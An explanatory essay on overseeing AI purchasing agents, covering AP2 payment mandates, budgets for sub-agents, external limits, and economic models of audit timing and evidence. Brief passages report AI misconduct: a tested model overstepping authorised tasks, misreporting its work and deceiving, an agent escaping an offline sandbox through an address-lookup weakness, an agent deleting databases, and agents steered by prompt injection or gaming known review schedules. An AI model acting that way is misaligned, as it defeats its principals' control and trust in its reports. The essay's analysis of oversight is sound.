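A supplier that receives an order from an agent needs to know whether the principal has authorised it. With authenticated delegation, the principal digitally signs a statement of what the agent may do, and others can check the signature before they deal with the agent. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that Google announced in September 2025, applies this to purchases. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies a procedure for agents that buy when no person is present:

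1. The principal approves a set of limits on a screen that no language model controls. This creates a signed "open mandate", which is tied to the agent's own digital key so that another agent cannot use it.
2. The agent chooses goods, and the supplier signs the resulting order.
3. The agent uses its key to sign a "closed mandate" for that exact order.
4. The company that holds the payment details compares the closed mandate with the principal's limits before it releases the means of payment. The supplier makes a similar comparison for the goods.

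These checks must run in ordinary code that always gives the same result for the same input. A language model may help choose the goods, but it must not decide whether the order is within the limits.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the limits a mandate can contain, including permitted suppliers and items, a price range, a number of payments, a total budget and a range of payment dates. For the purchasing agent, a mandate could name five suppliers, allow 32 payments totalling $32,000, and expire after ten days. The specification recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task.

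AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text that changes what a model does. They therefore treat every agent as a potential attacker and rely on the checks to limit the damage. This is sensible for purchasing, where an agent reads web pages and messages written by people who want its business. But an order steered to a supplier that pays a commission will still pass every check if the supplier is on the list and its price is within the permitted range.

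The rule against using one mandate for several overlapping orders is weaker than that assumption requires. Under AP2, the agent is not supposed to sign another order until it receives a receipt rejecting the previous one. Payment companies may reject overlapping orders, but the specification doesn't require them to, so part of the protection depends on the agent following the rule.

The rule for total budgets is stricter, since whoever checks a payment must add it to the earlier ones. If the company checking payments kept no record of them, the agent could exceed the budget through a series of payments that each looked acceptable.

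In a dispute, a signed mandate and the receipts can also show what the principal authorised and what the agent bought. They do not show which offers the agent rejected, so an auditor looking for steering would still need the agent's logs or fresh quotations from other suppliers.

In April 2026, Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. Lumar, a website analysis company, reported that as of 28 July 2026 the protocol had early pilots but no verified use in production by an outside company.

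### Budgets for sub-agents

A purchasing agent may start other agents to compare prices or negotiate with suppliers. If it gives each of five agents a copy of its $32,000 limit, the five can spend $160,000 in total. AP2's current version does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so the principal needs a separate rule.

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, propose that sub-agents' combined budgets must not exceed the budget of the agent that created them. An agent with $32,000 could give each of four sub-agents $7,000 and keep $4,000 in reserve. When a sub-agent finishes, its unspent money returns to a common pool. Each contract also specifies the tools the sub-agent may use, how long it may run and what counts as success.

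Like money, delegation is worth limiting in this way. Baxi would require every sub-agent to pass the tests for its task, so that an untested agent cannot use a trusted agent's authority. Who pays when a sub-agent breaks the rules is a separate question.

Ye and Tan begin with a case from late 2025 in which two research agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. The eight agent frameworks that Ye and Tan examined could all limit the number of steps an agent takes, but none had cost budgets or a rule linking sub-agents' budgets to their parent's.

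They then tested their own framework in four experiments that limited computing, not money. In the largest, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another checked it. In one condition, the pair had a limit of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds of revision. In the other, the pair had no token limit and up to six rounds.

| | With limits | Without a token budget |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per problem | 3,461 | 34,606 |
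| Average rounds of revision | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Problems solved | 37 of 70 | 42 of 70 |

The limits cut token use by 90%. The difference in problems solved could be due to chance, but a test with only 70 problems could easily miss a real loss of quality. The token budget itself probably contributed little to the saving, because the limited agents used only 7% of it on average. The smaller number of rounds and the running reminders of the remaining budget more likely explain it.

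A second experiment tested the rule for sub-agents on 50 research topics, each handled by a team of three. The three budgets never added up to more than the total, but one agent used 56,000 tokens from a budget of 40,000 before the software stopped it. The software can count the tokens used in a call to the model only after the call ends, so it can block the next call but cannot cut short the current one. Purchases are easier to limit because the software can check the price before paying.

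The other two experiments illustrate a benefit and a drawback of limits. In 24 exercises in writing urgent public messages, agents with limits used 23% fewer tokens for similar quality, and one agent without limits got stuck in a loop and never submitted an answer. On 50 logic puzzles, a model solved 70% when it had 30 seconds and no extended reasoning, and 86% when it had 90 seconds and a moderate amount of extended reasoning.

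The experiments show that such limits can stop runaway work, but none of these agents had anything to gain by evading them. A provider or a manipulated agent that was trying to evade the limits would be a harder test.

### Why limits belong outside the model

The easiest way to limit an agent is to state the limit in its instructions. Ye and Tan call this soft enforcement and use it alongside software that stops the agent from outside. They cite earlier research showing that models often exceed a stated token budget when it is tight. A principal that writes "spend no more than $32,000" in the instructions likewise relies on the model to comply.

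OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 gives a further reason not to rely on instructions alone. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, sometimes misreported what it had done, and behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. A provider that replaces the model behind a purchasing agent could therefore make the agent less obedient, even if the principal's instructions stay the same.

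The new model was also better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it gave up less often but would sometimes turn to external tools or services when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. A persistent purchasing agent might respond to a refused payment by splitting the order or looking for another card, as Cursor looked for a token. The press accounts do not report how often GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped, so a principal cannot estimate from them how likely this is.

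Limits outside the model work even when the agent misunderstands its instructions or misreports its spending, but only if someone has set them correctly. The PocketOS token was such a limit, and it failed because it allowed too much. An agent can also do harm with a permitted tool, just as a purchasing agent can steer orders among permitted suppliers. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in writing that an agent using Railway's newer connection cannot go rogue because it has only a fixed set of tools.

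External limits can also have gaps. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September 2026 with a different OpenAI model. An agent that was supposed to work without internet access found a weakness in the system that looks up web addresses and used it to reach a public chatbot. A monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. A purchasing agent placing one order a minute could place about 150 in that time. The software that enforces a cap of 32 orders should therefore refuse the 33rd without waiting for a person to respond to an alert.

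## How often should the principal look?

Earlier reviews reduce both exposure and the bond needed to deter steering, just as a cap on orders does. A purchasing agent that places 100 orders a month places only 25 between weekly reviews.

Frequent reviews also catch unintentional mistakes sooner. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that the agent starts using an outdated price list, which costs the principal $100 an order until a review reveals it. The mistake affects an average of 50 orders with monthly reviews, but only 12 or 13 with weekly reviews. The table assumes that each review costs $30 in staff time, in addition to the cost of auditing individual orders.

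| Reviews a month | Most the principal can lose to steering between reviews | Bond needed | Average monthly cost of reviews and price-list faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $5,030 | $280 |
| 2 | $5,000 | $2,708 | $185 |
| 4 | $2,500 | $1,730 | $183 |
| 20 | $500 | $1,105 | $613 |

Three reviews a month would be cheapest, at about $173. Most of the benefit of reviews comes from correcting faults. If capital costs 10% a year, weekly reviews save the provider about $28 a month by allowing a smaller bond, which is less than the $90 cost of the three extra reviews.

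These figures assume that an audit always detects steering and never flags an honest order as steered. When the evidence is less reliable, a principal who makes a judgement at every review can do worse than one who waits.

### Judging on too little evidence

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) showed this in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*. In a simple version of their model, two partners decide in each period whether to cooperate or cheat. Neither sees the other's choice, only a shared result that is good or bad partly by chance. If both cooperate, each receives π, and a partner who cheats gains an extra g. The partners can punish cheating only by ceasing to cooperate, which hurts them both.

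Let p be the chance of punishment when both partners are honest. Cheating raises it to ℓp, so ℓ measures how much likelier punishment is after cheating. If punishment costs a partner L in lost future income, cheating does not pay when

(ℓp − p)L ≥ g, which is the same as pL ≥ g/(ℓ − 1).

The term pL is what an honest partner loses on average in each period, because bad results sometimes occur by chance. The best payoff the partners can sustain is therefore

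π − g/(ℓ − 1).

With π = 1, g = 0.2 and ℓ = 1.5, this is 0.6. The partners lose 40% of the value of cooperation to punishments, even though nobody cheats.

Now suppose the partners learn their results only once every four periods, and punish only if all four were bad. Let the chance of a bad result be 30% when both are honest and 45% when one cheats. The chance of four bad results in a row is then 0.81% if both are honest throughout and 1.215% if one partner cheats once. Punishment is still 1.5 times as likely after cheating, so honest partners must still expect to lose 0.4. But they now lose it once every four periods, or 0.1 a period, so the payoff rises to 0.9.

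The saving comes from using one threat to deter cheating in all four periods. A partner tempted in the second period faces the same possible punishment as one tempted in the third, so each period doesn't need its own. Cheating more than once is even less attractive because the extra risk grows faster than the gain. Two periods of cheating make punishment 2.25 times as likely as honesty does.

The partners must be patient, however, because a rare punishment has to be severe. The loss L has to be about 1.33, little more than two periods' income, if they judge every period, and about 49 if they judge every four periods. They can impose a loss of 49 only if the partnership's future is worth at least 55 periods of cooperation at 0.9 each. Partners who care mainly about the near future would have to judge more often and accept the lower payoff.

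The results must also stay secret until the end. A partner who learned that the first result was good would know that four bad ones were now impossible, and could cheat in the other three periods without risk. A principal who wants this benefit can look at the agent's work every week, but can't tell the provider how it went. That conflicts with correcting faults early, since the provider would learn from a complaint in the second week that the week had gone badly, and could guess from silence that it had gone well.

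Better evidence can reduce the average loss as much as waiting does. If punishment were three times as likely after cheating as after honest behavior, the average loss from judging every period would be 0.2/2, or 0.1, the same as from judging every four periods with the weaker evidence. A principal who can get suppliers' commission records may gain more from them than from changing the review date.

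How often the principal should look also depends on whether the evidence is good or bad news, a distinction Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce draw. Suppose an honest agent finds an exceptional bargain on 1% of orders and a dishonest one on 0.5%. One order without a bargain is almost no evidence of dishonesty, because it is only 1.005 times as likely if the agent is dishonest. A hundred orders without a bargain are about 1.65 times as likely. Bad news can be useful much sooner. If goods fail on arrival in 1% of steered orders and 0.1% of honest ones, a single failure is ten times as likely after steering.

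### When somebody receives the forfeit

The partners in this model can punish each other only by destroying something they both value. A bond transfers money instead, so there is much less reason to wait.

Suppose an auditor gives the purchasing agent a pass or a fail each week, and fails 30% of honest weeks and 45% of weeks in which the agent steered every order. Steering for a week earns the provider $1,250 but raises the chance of a fail by only 15 percentage points, so the forfeit for each failed week must be about $8,333 to deter it. An honest provider then loses $2,500 a week on average, or $10,000 a month. If the principal receives this money, it can pay a monthly fee that is $10,000 higher, and neither side is worse off on average. Judging the agent every week therefore wastes no money, as long as the provider can tolerate the swings in its income.

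If the forfeits go to charity to discourage false accusations, the two sides together lose $10,000 a month, so waiting becomes valuable again. If the provider forfeits money only after failing all four weeks, its average loss falls to $2,500 a month, and an honest provider would pay about once in ten years. But the forfeit would have to be about $309,000, and many small providers could not raise that much. At 10% a year, the deposit would also cost about $2,570 a month, which is a third of the saving.

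A contract that ends after a bad review lies between these cases. The provider loses future profit and the principal has to find another agent, so some value disappears, as it does in the partnership. The more it costs to replace a provider, the more evidence the principal should gather before dismissing one.

### Future work as a reward

Some principals can't offer large rewards or demand large forfeits. In *Midterm Review*, Cetemen, Kim and colleagues (2026) ask when such a principal should evaluate an agent before the job is finished. In their model, the agent chooses whether to work or shirk, and its output also varies by chance. The principal may hold one review during the job and can pay the agent between zero and a cap, M.

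If M is large, the principal does best to wait until the end and offer a single large prize for a good final result. If M is small, that prize may be too weak, and a review gives the principal another incentive to offer. An agent that expects to profit from the second half of a job wants to keep the job, preferably on easy terms. The principal has to pay that profit, a rent, anyway to motivate the later work, and a review lets the principal use it to reward the earlier work too.

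The best contract sorts every possible review score into at most four outcomes:

- After a poor score, the job ends without payment.
- After a middling score, the agent continues but must reach a demanding final target to earn M.
- After a better score, it continues with an easier target.
- After an exceptional score, it sometimes receives M at once and does no more work.

The last outcome makes sense because once the principal has promised the largest payment it can make, it can only reward the agent further by sparing it some work. This would matter less to an AI provider than to an employee, since running a purchasing agent for another month costs the provider little. The first three outcomes apply more easily to AI agents. A principal on a six-month contract could end it after a poor third month, or lower the savings target for the final bonus after a good one.

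Cetemen and colleagues find that a review can sustain full effort when a final prize alone can't. The review shouldn't come too early, though. Suppose work produces an average of $1,000 a month more than shirking, chance moves a month's output by about $1,000 either way, and effort costs the agent $500 a month. To motivate one stretch of work by rewarding good output, the principal needs to offer at least the following prize.

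| Length of the stretch | Agent's cost of effort | Smallest prize that works | Prize as a multiple of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $2,000 | $2,930 | 1.5 |
| 2 months | $1,000 | $1,921 | 1.9 |
| 1 month | $500 | $1,306 | 2.6 |
| 1 day | $25 | $281 | 11 |

A day's output depends almost entirely on luck, so a prize based on it must be large compared with the effort it is meant to encourage. A principal who reviews the work after one day must motivate that day separately, on almost no evidence, when the incentives for the whole job would have covered it at little extra cost. In the model, a review close enough to the start is always worse than no review. A very late review is also flawed, because it leaves little future work to offer as a reward.

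The model is about effort, and in it the agent's past work gives no information about how good the agent will be later. A principal trying out an unfamiliar AI agent also wants to learn whether it works at all, so a review in the first week can be worthwhile.

### Surprise or schedule

A principal who has decided how often to look must still decide whether to announce the dates. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies a firm whose quality changes over time and depends partly on its effort. An inspection reveals the firm's quality on that day. If the firm knows the date, it has a strong reason to make an effort just before the inspection and little reason just after.

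The cheapest way to keep the firm putting in effort is to make an inspection equally likely at every moment, however recent the last one was. For the purchasing agent, this could mean a 5% chance of a review each working day, which averages about one a month. Fixed dates are better when the inspector mainly wants information, because an inspection soon after the last one is unlikely to find anything new. Varas and colleagues give restaurant hygiene as a case for random inspections and aircraft safety as a case for fixed ones. American rules require aircraft checks every 400 to 600 flight hours.

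When both purposes matter, the best policy gives a firm that has just passed an inspection a fixed period without inspections. When that period ends, the inspector visits some firms immediately, and the rest face a constant chance of a visit from then on. A period without inspections can also save money when inspections sometimes miss misconduct, because a second check soon after the first is likely to miss the same things.

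Surprise matters less if the review covers past conduct. A restaurant can clean its kitchen the night before an inspection, but a purchasing agent's provider can't change last week's orders if the supplier and the bank keep their own records. If an auditor picks 5% of the month's orders at random, an order placed on the 2nd is as likely to be audited as one placed on the 30th, even if everyone knows the review date. Fixed dates are dangerous when the principal examines only the latest orders or the current state of the accounts.

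Cetemen and colleagues summarise research in which the best timing of inspections also depends on whether effort mainly brings about breakthroughs or prevents breakdowns. Suppose the agent's job is to find a new supplier and ends when it succeeds. An honest agent will often finish before a scheduled inspection, so the principal doesn't have to inspect it, while an agent that shirks will still have the job when the inspection comes. Fixed dates therefore work well. If the job is to prevent breakdowns, such as running out of stock, an agent that shirks may well cause one and lose the job before a distant inspection, so the inspection hardly deters it. Random dates work better here because they put some inspections early without giving the agent a period it knows to be safe.

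Random timing can leave long gaps between reviews. With a 5% chance of a review each day, there is a 13% chance that 40 working days pass without one, during which the agent could place 200 orders. A cap of 100 orders that renews only after a review would prevent the agent from placing that many unreviewed, but about 36% of the time it would stop an honest agent before a review took place. One compromise is to choose the review date at random but set a deadline for it.

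The principal must also keep to the plan. If it believes that the threat of inspection has kept the agent honest, it will be tempted to save money by skipping the inspection. The provider can see when the principal misses a scheduled inspection, but when the dates are random, it can't easily tell whether one was skipped. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) studies a principal who can't commit to a plan in advance, and finds that regular inspection cycles work best, with a pause while the agent is voluntarily reporting a problem. Software that draws the dates and starts the audits automatically would make a random plan easier to keep.

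Principals may also be able to choose what an inspection measures. In *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong, 2022), the principal designs the monitoring. When the principal wants the agent to exert effort throughout, the best design produces rare but informative bad news that leads to immediate dismissal. Over time, this news becomes more precise and less frequent. For a purchasing agent, that might mean replacing many quick price checks with an occasional full investigation of one order.

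### What inspections taught Chilean fish vendors

An experiment in Chile tested the effects of how predictable and how frequent inspections were. The country bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, while the fish reproduces, but many market vendors sell it anyway. Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak (2018), in *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, worked with the national fisheries agency to vary its inspections in September 2015. The penalty was confiscation of the fish and a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings for a typical vendor.

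The sample contained 106 circuits, groups of vendors who move together between street markets on different days of the week. Inspectors visited 83 of them. The researchers randomly assigned 39 of these to a predictable schedule, such as every Tuesday at 10 a.m., and 44 to an unpredictable one. In a separate draw, they assigned 34 circuits to frequent visits, about twice a week, and 49 to one visit a week. To find out what vendors really sold, they sent 29 people posing as shoppers, who made about 900 visits to stalls and asked for hake if they saw none.

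The shoppers found that some vendors hid fresh hake, often in a cooler behind the price board. Others put fresh hake on ice and claimed it was frozen hake caught legally in August. The ban covered frozen hake too, but inspectors were lenient about it. The shoppers found neither trick in markets far from any inspections.

The table shows how much the share of stalls selling hake changed, in percentage points, compared with markets that had neither inspections nor the publicity campaign the researchers ran at the same time.

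| Inspections | Fresh hake on display | Hake of any kind, including hidden or "frozen" |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | −9 | −6 |
| Unpredictable | −24 | −19 |
| Frequent | −6 | −7 |
| Once a week | −20 | −16 |

The effects of predictable and of frequent inspections were too small to distinguish from chance. Vendors hid fish about 3.5 times as often under frequent, predictable visits as under any other combination. Under predictable visits, the share of stalls selling "frozen" hake rose from 7.2% in the first half of the month to 10% in the second. Fish that vendors had really frozen in August should have become scarcer over the month, as it did in markets without inspections.

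Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak conclude that each visit taught vendors something about how inspectors worked. That fits the pattern, but the evidence that one schedule beat another is weaker than it looks in the table. Each figure compares inspected markets with uninspected ones, and the margins of error for the schedules overlap. The experiment also lasted only a month.

That limit matters because the disadvantage of frequent inspections may be temporary. In *Slippery Fish*, a later version of the study, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) model a vendor who learns from each visit how likely the next one is and how to avoid a fine. In their simulation, the chance of a visit in each period is 50% under the frequent regime and 30% under the other. Frequent visits deter more sales at first, but fewer between about the 12th and 24th periods, because vendors learn to avoid fines sooner. Once vendors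 under both regimes have learned all they can, frequent visits deter more again.

A provider could learn from audits in the same way, and perhaps much faster than a fish vendor. If a thousand customers each audit five orders a month, the provider sees the results of 5,000 audits a month and can use them to adjust the agent that serves every customer. The provider could do this even if the agent keeps no memory between tasks, because the provider keeps the records.

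Auditing less often would slow this learning, but closing the loophole is a better remedy. Chilean inspectors could have opened the coolers and fined vendors for frozen hake. An auditor can also vary what it examines, looking at prices one month, quality the next and rejected quotations after that. Unpredictable schedules were fairly cheap in Chile, raising the fisheries agency's costs by about 10%.

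### Checks inside a long task

Reviews on a fixed schedule suit an agent that handles a stream of separate orders. But in one long task, each step builds on earlier ones, so a mistake can spoil everything after it.

Suppose the principal asks the agent to equip a workshop, which takes 60 steps, such as specifying machines, collecting quotations and arranging delivery. Each step has a 1% chance of introducing a mistake that wastes any later work done before someone finds it. Redoing a step costs $20. A check costs $30 and always finds the mistake. The table compares schedules of evenly spaced checks, each including one at the end, and ignores the small chance of further mistakes in the repeated work.

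| Steps between checks | Cost of checks | Average cost of wasted steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $30 | $303 | $333 |
| 30 | $60 | $169 | $229 |
| 20 | $90 | $118 | $208 |
| 10 | $180 | $64 | $244 |
| 1 | $1,800 | $12 | $1,812 |

The best spacing between checks is roughly √(2c/(ew)) steps, where c is the cost of a check, w is the cost of redoing a step, and e is the chance of a mistake at each step. Here that is about 17 steps. Because of the square root, an agent that makes a quarter as many mistakes needs checks half as often. Engineers use similar reasoning to decide how often a long computation should save its progress.

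Evenly spaced checks make sense only if all steps matter equally. Suppose the principal plans checks after steps 20, 40 and 60, but at step 36 the agent pays a supplier a nonrefundable $50,000 deposit. The chance of a mistake in steps 21 to 35 is 14%. If any such mistake makes the agent order the wrong machine, the principal loses $7,000 on average. Moving the second check from step 40 to step 35 avoids that loss and adds almost nothing to the cost of wasted work.

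Another good time to check is just after a decision that much of the later work relies on. A wrong machine specification spoils every quotation the agent collects, while a wrong delivery date may need only one email to fix. The principal could therefore read the specification before the agent contacts any suppliers, read the shortlist before it pays a deposit, and leave most steps in between unchecked.

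More checks help only if the reviewer keeps paying attention. If doing six checks instead of three makes the reviewer skim, so that each check catches only half of the mistakes, the principal pays $90 more and may waste more steps. The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests this is a real danger.

An agent may also exploit checks it knows are coming if it or its provider wants to misbehave. If the reviewer sees only the current shortlist, the agent can leave out a cheaper supplier unnoticed. A reviewer who can open the full log since the last check, including rejected quotations, can still find the omission. The principal can add occasional unannounced checks to see whether the agent behaves differently when it does not expect one.

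### Harm that happens during the wait

In the models of partnerships, midterm reviews and random inspections, the right arrangement makes the agent behave well, so waiting for more evidence is safe. For example, the partners who judge each other every four periods never cheat, so no harm builds up between judgments.

An AI agent can cause harm for reasons that no forfeit affects, such as a software fault or a forged invoice. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that a fault begins and makes the agent order unusable goods at a cost of $1,000 a day. If the principal looks only once a month, the fault lasts ten working days on average and costs $10,000, so the expected cost is $500 a month. The principal has to weigh this against the savings from waiting. If the fault could cost $20,000 a day, the expected cost would be $10,000 a month, which is more than the $7,500 that judging the agent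 monthly saved in forfeits to charity.

The principal can avoid part of this conflict by looking for different things at different times. Software could check every day for a jump in spending or an unknown bank account and stop the agent if it found either, while the auditor withheld the evidence about steering until the end of the month. Stopping the agent because of an unknown bank account reveals little about whether the auditor suspects steering, so it need not weaken the monthly incentive.

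Some harm is complete as soon as the agent acts. If the agent pays $32,000 to a fraudster who empties the account within minutes, a daily review recovers no more than a monthly one. More frequent reviews would not have helped when the coding agent deleted PocketOS's databases either. In such cases, the principal needs a safeguard that acts before the payment or deletion goes through.

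## What can totals and averages reveal about an agent's conduct?

When the principal reviews an agent's work, it may see only a total. How much it can learn from that total depends on how much totals vary when the agent is honest. Suppose an honest agent pays an average of $1,000 for an ordinary order, with a standard deviation of $100, and each price is independent of the others. The total for 100 orders then averages $100,000, with a standard deviation of only $1,000, because high and low prices partly cancel. In general, the standard deviation of a total of n independent prices is √n times that of one price.

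If a steered order costs $100 extra, steering all 100 orders adds $10,000, or ten standard deviations, which is far more than chance would produce. Steering five adds $500, which is less than the chance variation in most months.

Suppose the principal investigates whenever the total is more than two standard deviations above its average, which happens in 2.3% of honest months. The table gives the chance of an investigation if honest totals have a standard deviation of $1,000, $2,000 or $6,000. The profit-share example used $6,000 for a month of changing material prices, and $2,000 after adjusting for a price index.

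| Orders steered | $1,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7% | 4% | 3% |
| 20 | 50% | 16% | 5% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 69% | 12% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 99.9% | 37% |

If prices are independent, persistent steering is easier to see over more orders. An agent that steers 5% of its orders moves the total by half a standard deviation over 100 orders, two over 1,600 and five over 10,000. But a rise in material prices affects every order, so it does not average out. If the principal's estimate of the average honest price is $20 too low, its forecast for 10,000 orders is $200,000 too low, which is four times the $50,000 that steering 5% of them adds.

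### A benchmark the agent can influence

Firms rarely know what an honest agent would have paid. If the principal compares this month's total with last month's instead, both totals vary by chance, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of $1,414. The agent can steer about 28 orders, rather than 20, before the expected difference reaches two standard deviations. An agent that has steered every order since its first day never causes a rise in the monthly total.

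The agent may also help set the benchmark. If it drafts next month's budget at $1,100 an order, it can steer all 100 orders and finish on budget. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) recalls a similar problem from his first job, at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom. He had to collect data from its factories for a model that top management would use for planning, but the factory staff wanted to know which numbers would win them enough resources. He came to doubt the data and recommended abandoning the project.

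Prices paid by other buyers make a better benchmark. Holmström explains that comparing agents is useful when some agents' results reveal outside conditions that affect the others. If similar firms also paid 3% more this month, higher material prices are a likely reason. The comparison fails if the same agent buys for those firms and steers their orders too (see "Who answers when one agent acts in many places?"). Agents that know they are competing with one another may also collude.

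### Totals as a basis for pay

A total that is too noisy to prove misconduct can still be a good basis for pay. With a 50% profit share, steering five orders costs the provider $250 on average, whether the standard deviation of the total is $1,000 or $6,000, although the noise does make the provider's income riskier.

A threshold is much less effective against small amounts of steering. Suppose the provider forfeits its whole bond if the total is more than two standard deviations above the expected total. Even with a standard deviation of $1,000, steering one order raises the chance of a forfeit by only 0.6 percentage points. The bond would have to be about $8,400 to deter that steering, compared with $1,000 under the 5% audits. An honest provider would also lose its bond about once every 44 months.

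Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (1987) identifies conditions under which the best pay formula depends only on totals. The agent works for many periods under unchanging circumstances and can adjust its conduct as results arrive. Its wealth does not affect how much it dislikes a given gamble. If each of 100 orders can turn out cheap, normal or expensive, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible sequences, but the best pay formula uses only the three counts and a fixed amount of money for each kind of result.

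A bonus tied to a monthly total can fail partly because the agent can adjust its conduct as the month goes on. Suppose the provider gets a bonus if the total stays below $100,000. If the agent has spent $1,500 less than expected after 90 orders, it can steer the last ten and still have about a 94% chance of the bonus. If it has spent $1,500 more than expected, it has almost no chance of the bonus, so it has little to lose by steering the last ten. Paying the provider a fixed share of every dollar saved keeps the incentive the same throughout the month.

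Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a principal that can observe only revenue, costs or profit should pay a linear function of those totals, though it might do better if it could also see the three counts. Their model does not fit a provider that shares gains but not losses, because that provider's pay cannot keep falling in a bad month.

Whether individual records add anything to a total or average depends on what the agent can do. Holmström notes that if prices follow a normal distribution with a known spread and the agent can only raise or lower all of them together, the average contains all the information the prices provide about its conduct. But a purchasing agent can steer some orders and leave others alone. If it steers half of them, the standard deviation of individual prices rises from $100 to about $112, which the total does not show.

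The number of losses is sometimes more useful than their total in dollars. In Holmström's example of insurance against break-ins, if the customer's precautions affect only whether a break-in happens, the customer should pay the same deductible however much the thief takes. Similarly, if poor testing makes an agent more likely to pay a fraudster but does not affect how much the fraudster asks for, the number of fraudulent payments is better evidence of poor testing than the amount lost.

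### Reviewing a cumulative score

A principal can also use a total to decide whether to keep cooperating. *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (Radner, 1985) analyses an arrangement in which the agent receives the same pay throughout a review phase, whatever its results. At the end of the phase, the principal counts the successes. If there are enough, a new phase begins. Otherwise, the two sides spend some time on the worse terms they would reach if they dealt only once, and then start again.

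The agent's quota is Ra − B, where R is the number of periods, a is the chance of success when the agent behaves as agreed, and B is an allowance for bad luck. For the purchasing agent, each order is a period, and it counts as a success if the price is no higher than an index. If an honest agent succeeds 80% of the time and the allowance is ten, its quota for 100 orders is 70, which it misses in fewer than 1% of reviews.

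The allowance also gives a dishonest agent some leeway, but that leeway is a smaller share of the work in a longer review. Radner lets B grow faster than √R but more slowly than R. With an allowance of 160 for 10,000 orders, an honest agent would be extremely unlikely to fail, and only 1.6% of the orders would be excused, compared with 10% in the shorter review. He proves that if both sides are patient enough, such reviews can bring them as close as they like to an efficient outcome without a binding contract.

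The proof assumes that the periods are independent and have the same odds. Radner notes that his analysis would not generally hold if the agent learned something at the start that mattered throughout, such as news of a year-long shortage of valves.

The agent also has little reason to behave well once the result of a review is certain. If it has 70 successes after 85 orders, it can steer the remaining 15 and still pass. If it has only 50, it will miss the quota even if every remaining order succeeds, so steering them won't change the result. To reduce this problem, Radner suggests giving the agent a share of any successes above the quota and a longer penalty for a larger shortfall.

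Hiding the score would also make coasting harder. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, examine how much a principal gains by keeping performance signals private. They find that, under a condition on how well the signals distinguish kinds of conduct, as the players become more patient, inefficiency shrinks at a similar rate whether the signals are private or public. Secrecy may still help at a given level of patience, but a provider that can see its agent's orders and the price index can work out the score.

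### Quotas for claims nobody checks

The principal can sometimes rely on a count without knowing whether any individual decision was right. Suppose a fast but expensive supplier is the right choice only for urgent orders, which make up 20% of the total, and the agent alone knows which orders are urgent. The supplier pays the provider $50 per order, so an agent that serves the provider would describe every order as urgent.

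The principal could instead require the agent to describe exactly 20 of every 100 orders as urgent. The provider would then earn $1,000 whichever 20 the agent chose. Even a tiny share of the principal's savings would make choosing the right ones more profitable.

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) proves a general version of this result. In one example, two people vote on a series of proposals. In a single vote, either could claim to feel strongly. If each may make that claim on only half of the proposals, both do best to save it for the ones they care about most. With many linked decisions, no payments are needed for the outcomes to approach those of honest reporting.

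A quota forces some false reports because the number of urgent orders varies by chance. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the proportion of forced errors falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of decisions.

| Orders | Required urgent claims | Average number of wrong choices | Proportion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.7 | 13% |
| 100 | 20 | 3.2 | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 32 | 0.3% |

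The principal must know the true frequency of urgent orders. If 25% of orders are urgent but the quota stays at 20%, the agent makes about 5.5 wrong choices per 100 orders, and having more orders cannot bring the share of wrong choices below 5%.

The theorem also assumes that the decisions are independent, that their benefits add up, and that no other rule would make everyone better off on average. This last assumption removes the agent's incentive to swap one claim for another. Suppose the expensive supplier paid $80 for a non-urgent order and $50 for an urgent one. The provider would gain $30 each time the agent moved a claim from an urgent order to a non-urgent one. The agent could meet the quota exactly with 20 false claims.

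Timing is another problem. If the agent uses its 20 claims by the 25th of the month, it must send any urgent order later that month to the slow supplier. Jackson and Sonnenschein extend their result to decisions made one after another if everyone is patient, but a firm whose production line is waiting for a part may not be.

### Trusting a supervisor with many projects

Predictable totals can also make a supervisor easier to trust. Diamond's *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring* (1996) uses this to explain why people put money in banks instead of lending it to businesses themselves. In his example, a borrower needs $1 million from 10,000 investors who have $100 each. The project has an 80% chance of returning $1.4 million and otherwise returns $1 million, but only the borrower sees the result. A profit share is useless because the borrower can report no profit and keep the money.

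The investors could demand a fixed repayment and shut the project down if they did not get it. A shutdown yields nothing, so they would have to demand $1,312,500 to earn 5% on average. The borrower could not pay that after a bad result, so the investors would shut down one project in five, at an average cost of $200,000 per project.

A lender that monitored the project could accept $1 million after a bad result and keep the business open. Monitoring costs $200 for one lender but $2 million if all 10,000 investors do it separately. Let K be the cost of one lender's monitoring, D the cost of making a delegated monitor trustworthy, S the saving from monitoring and m the number of investors. Delegation is worthwhile when

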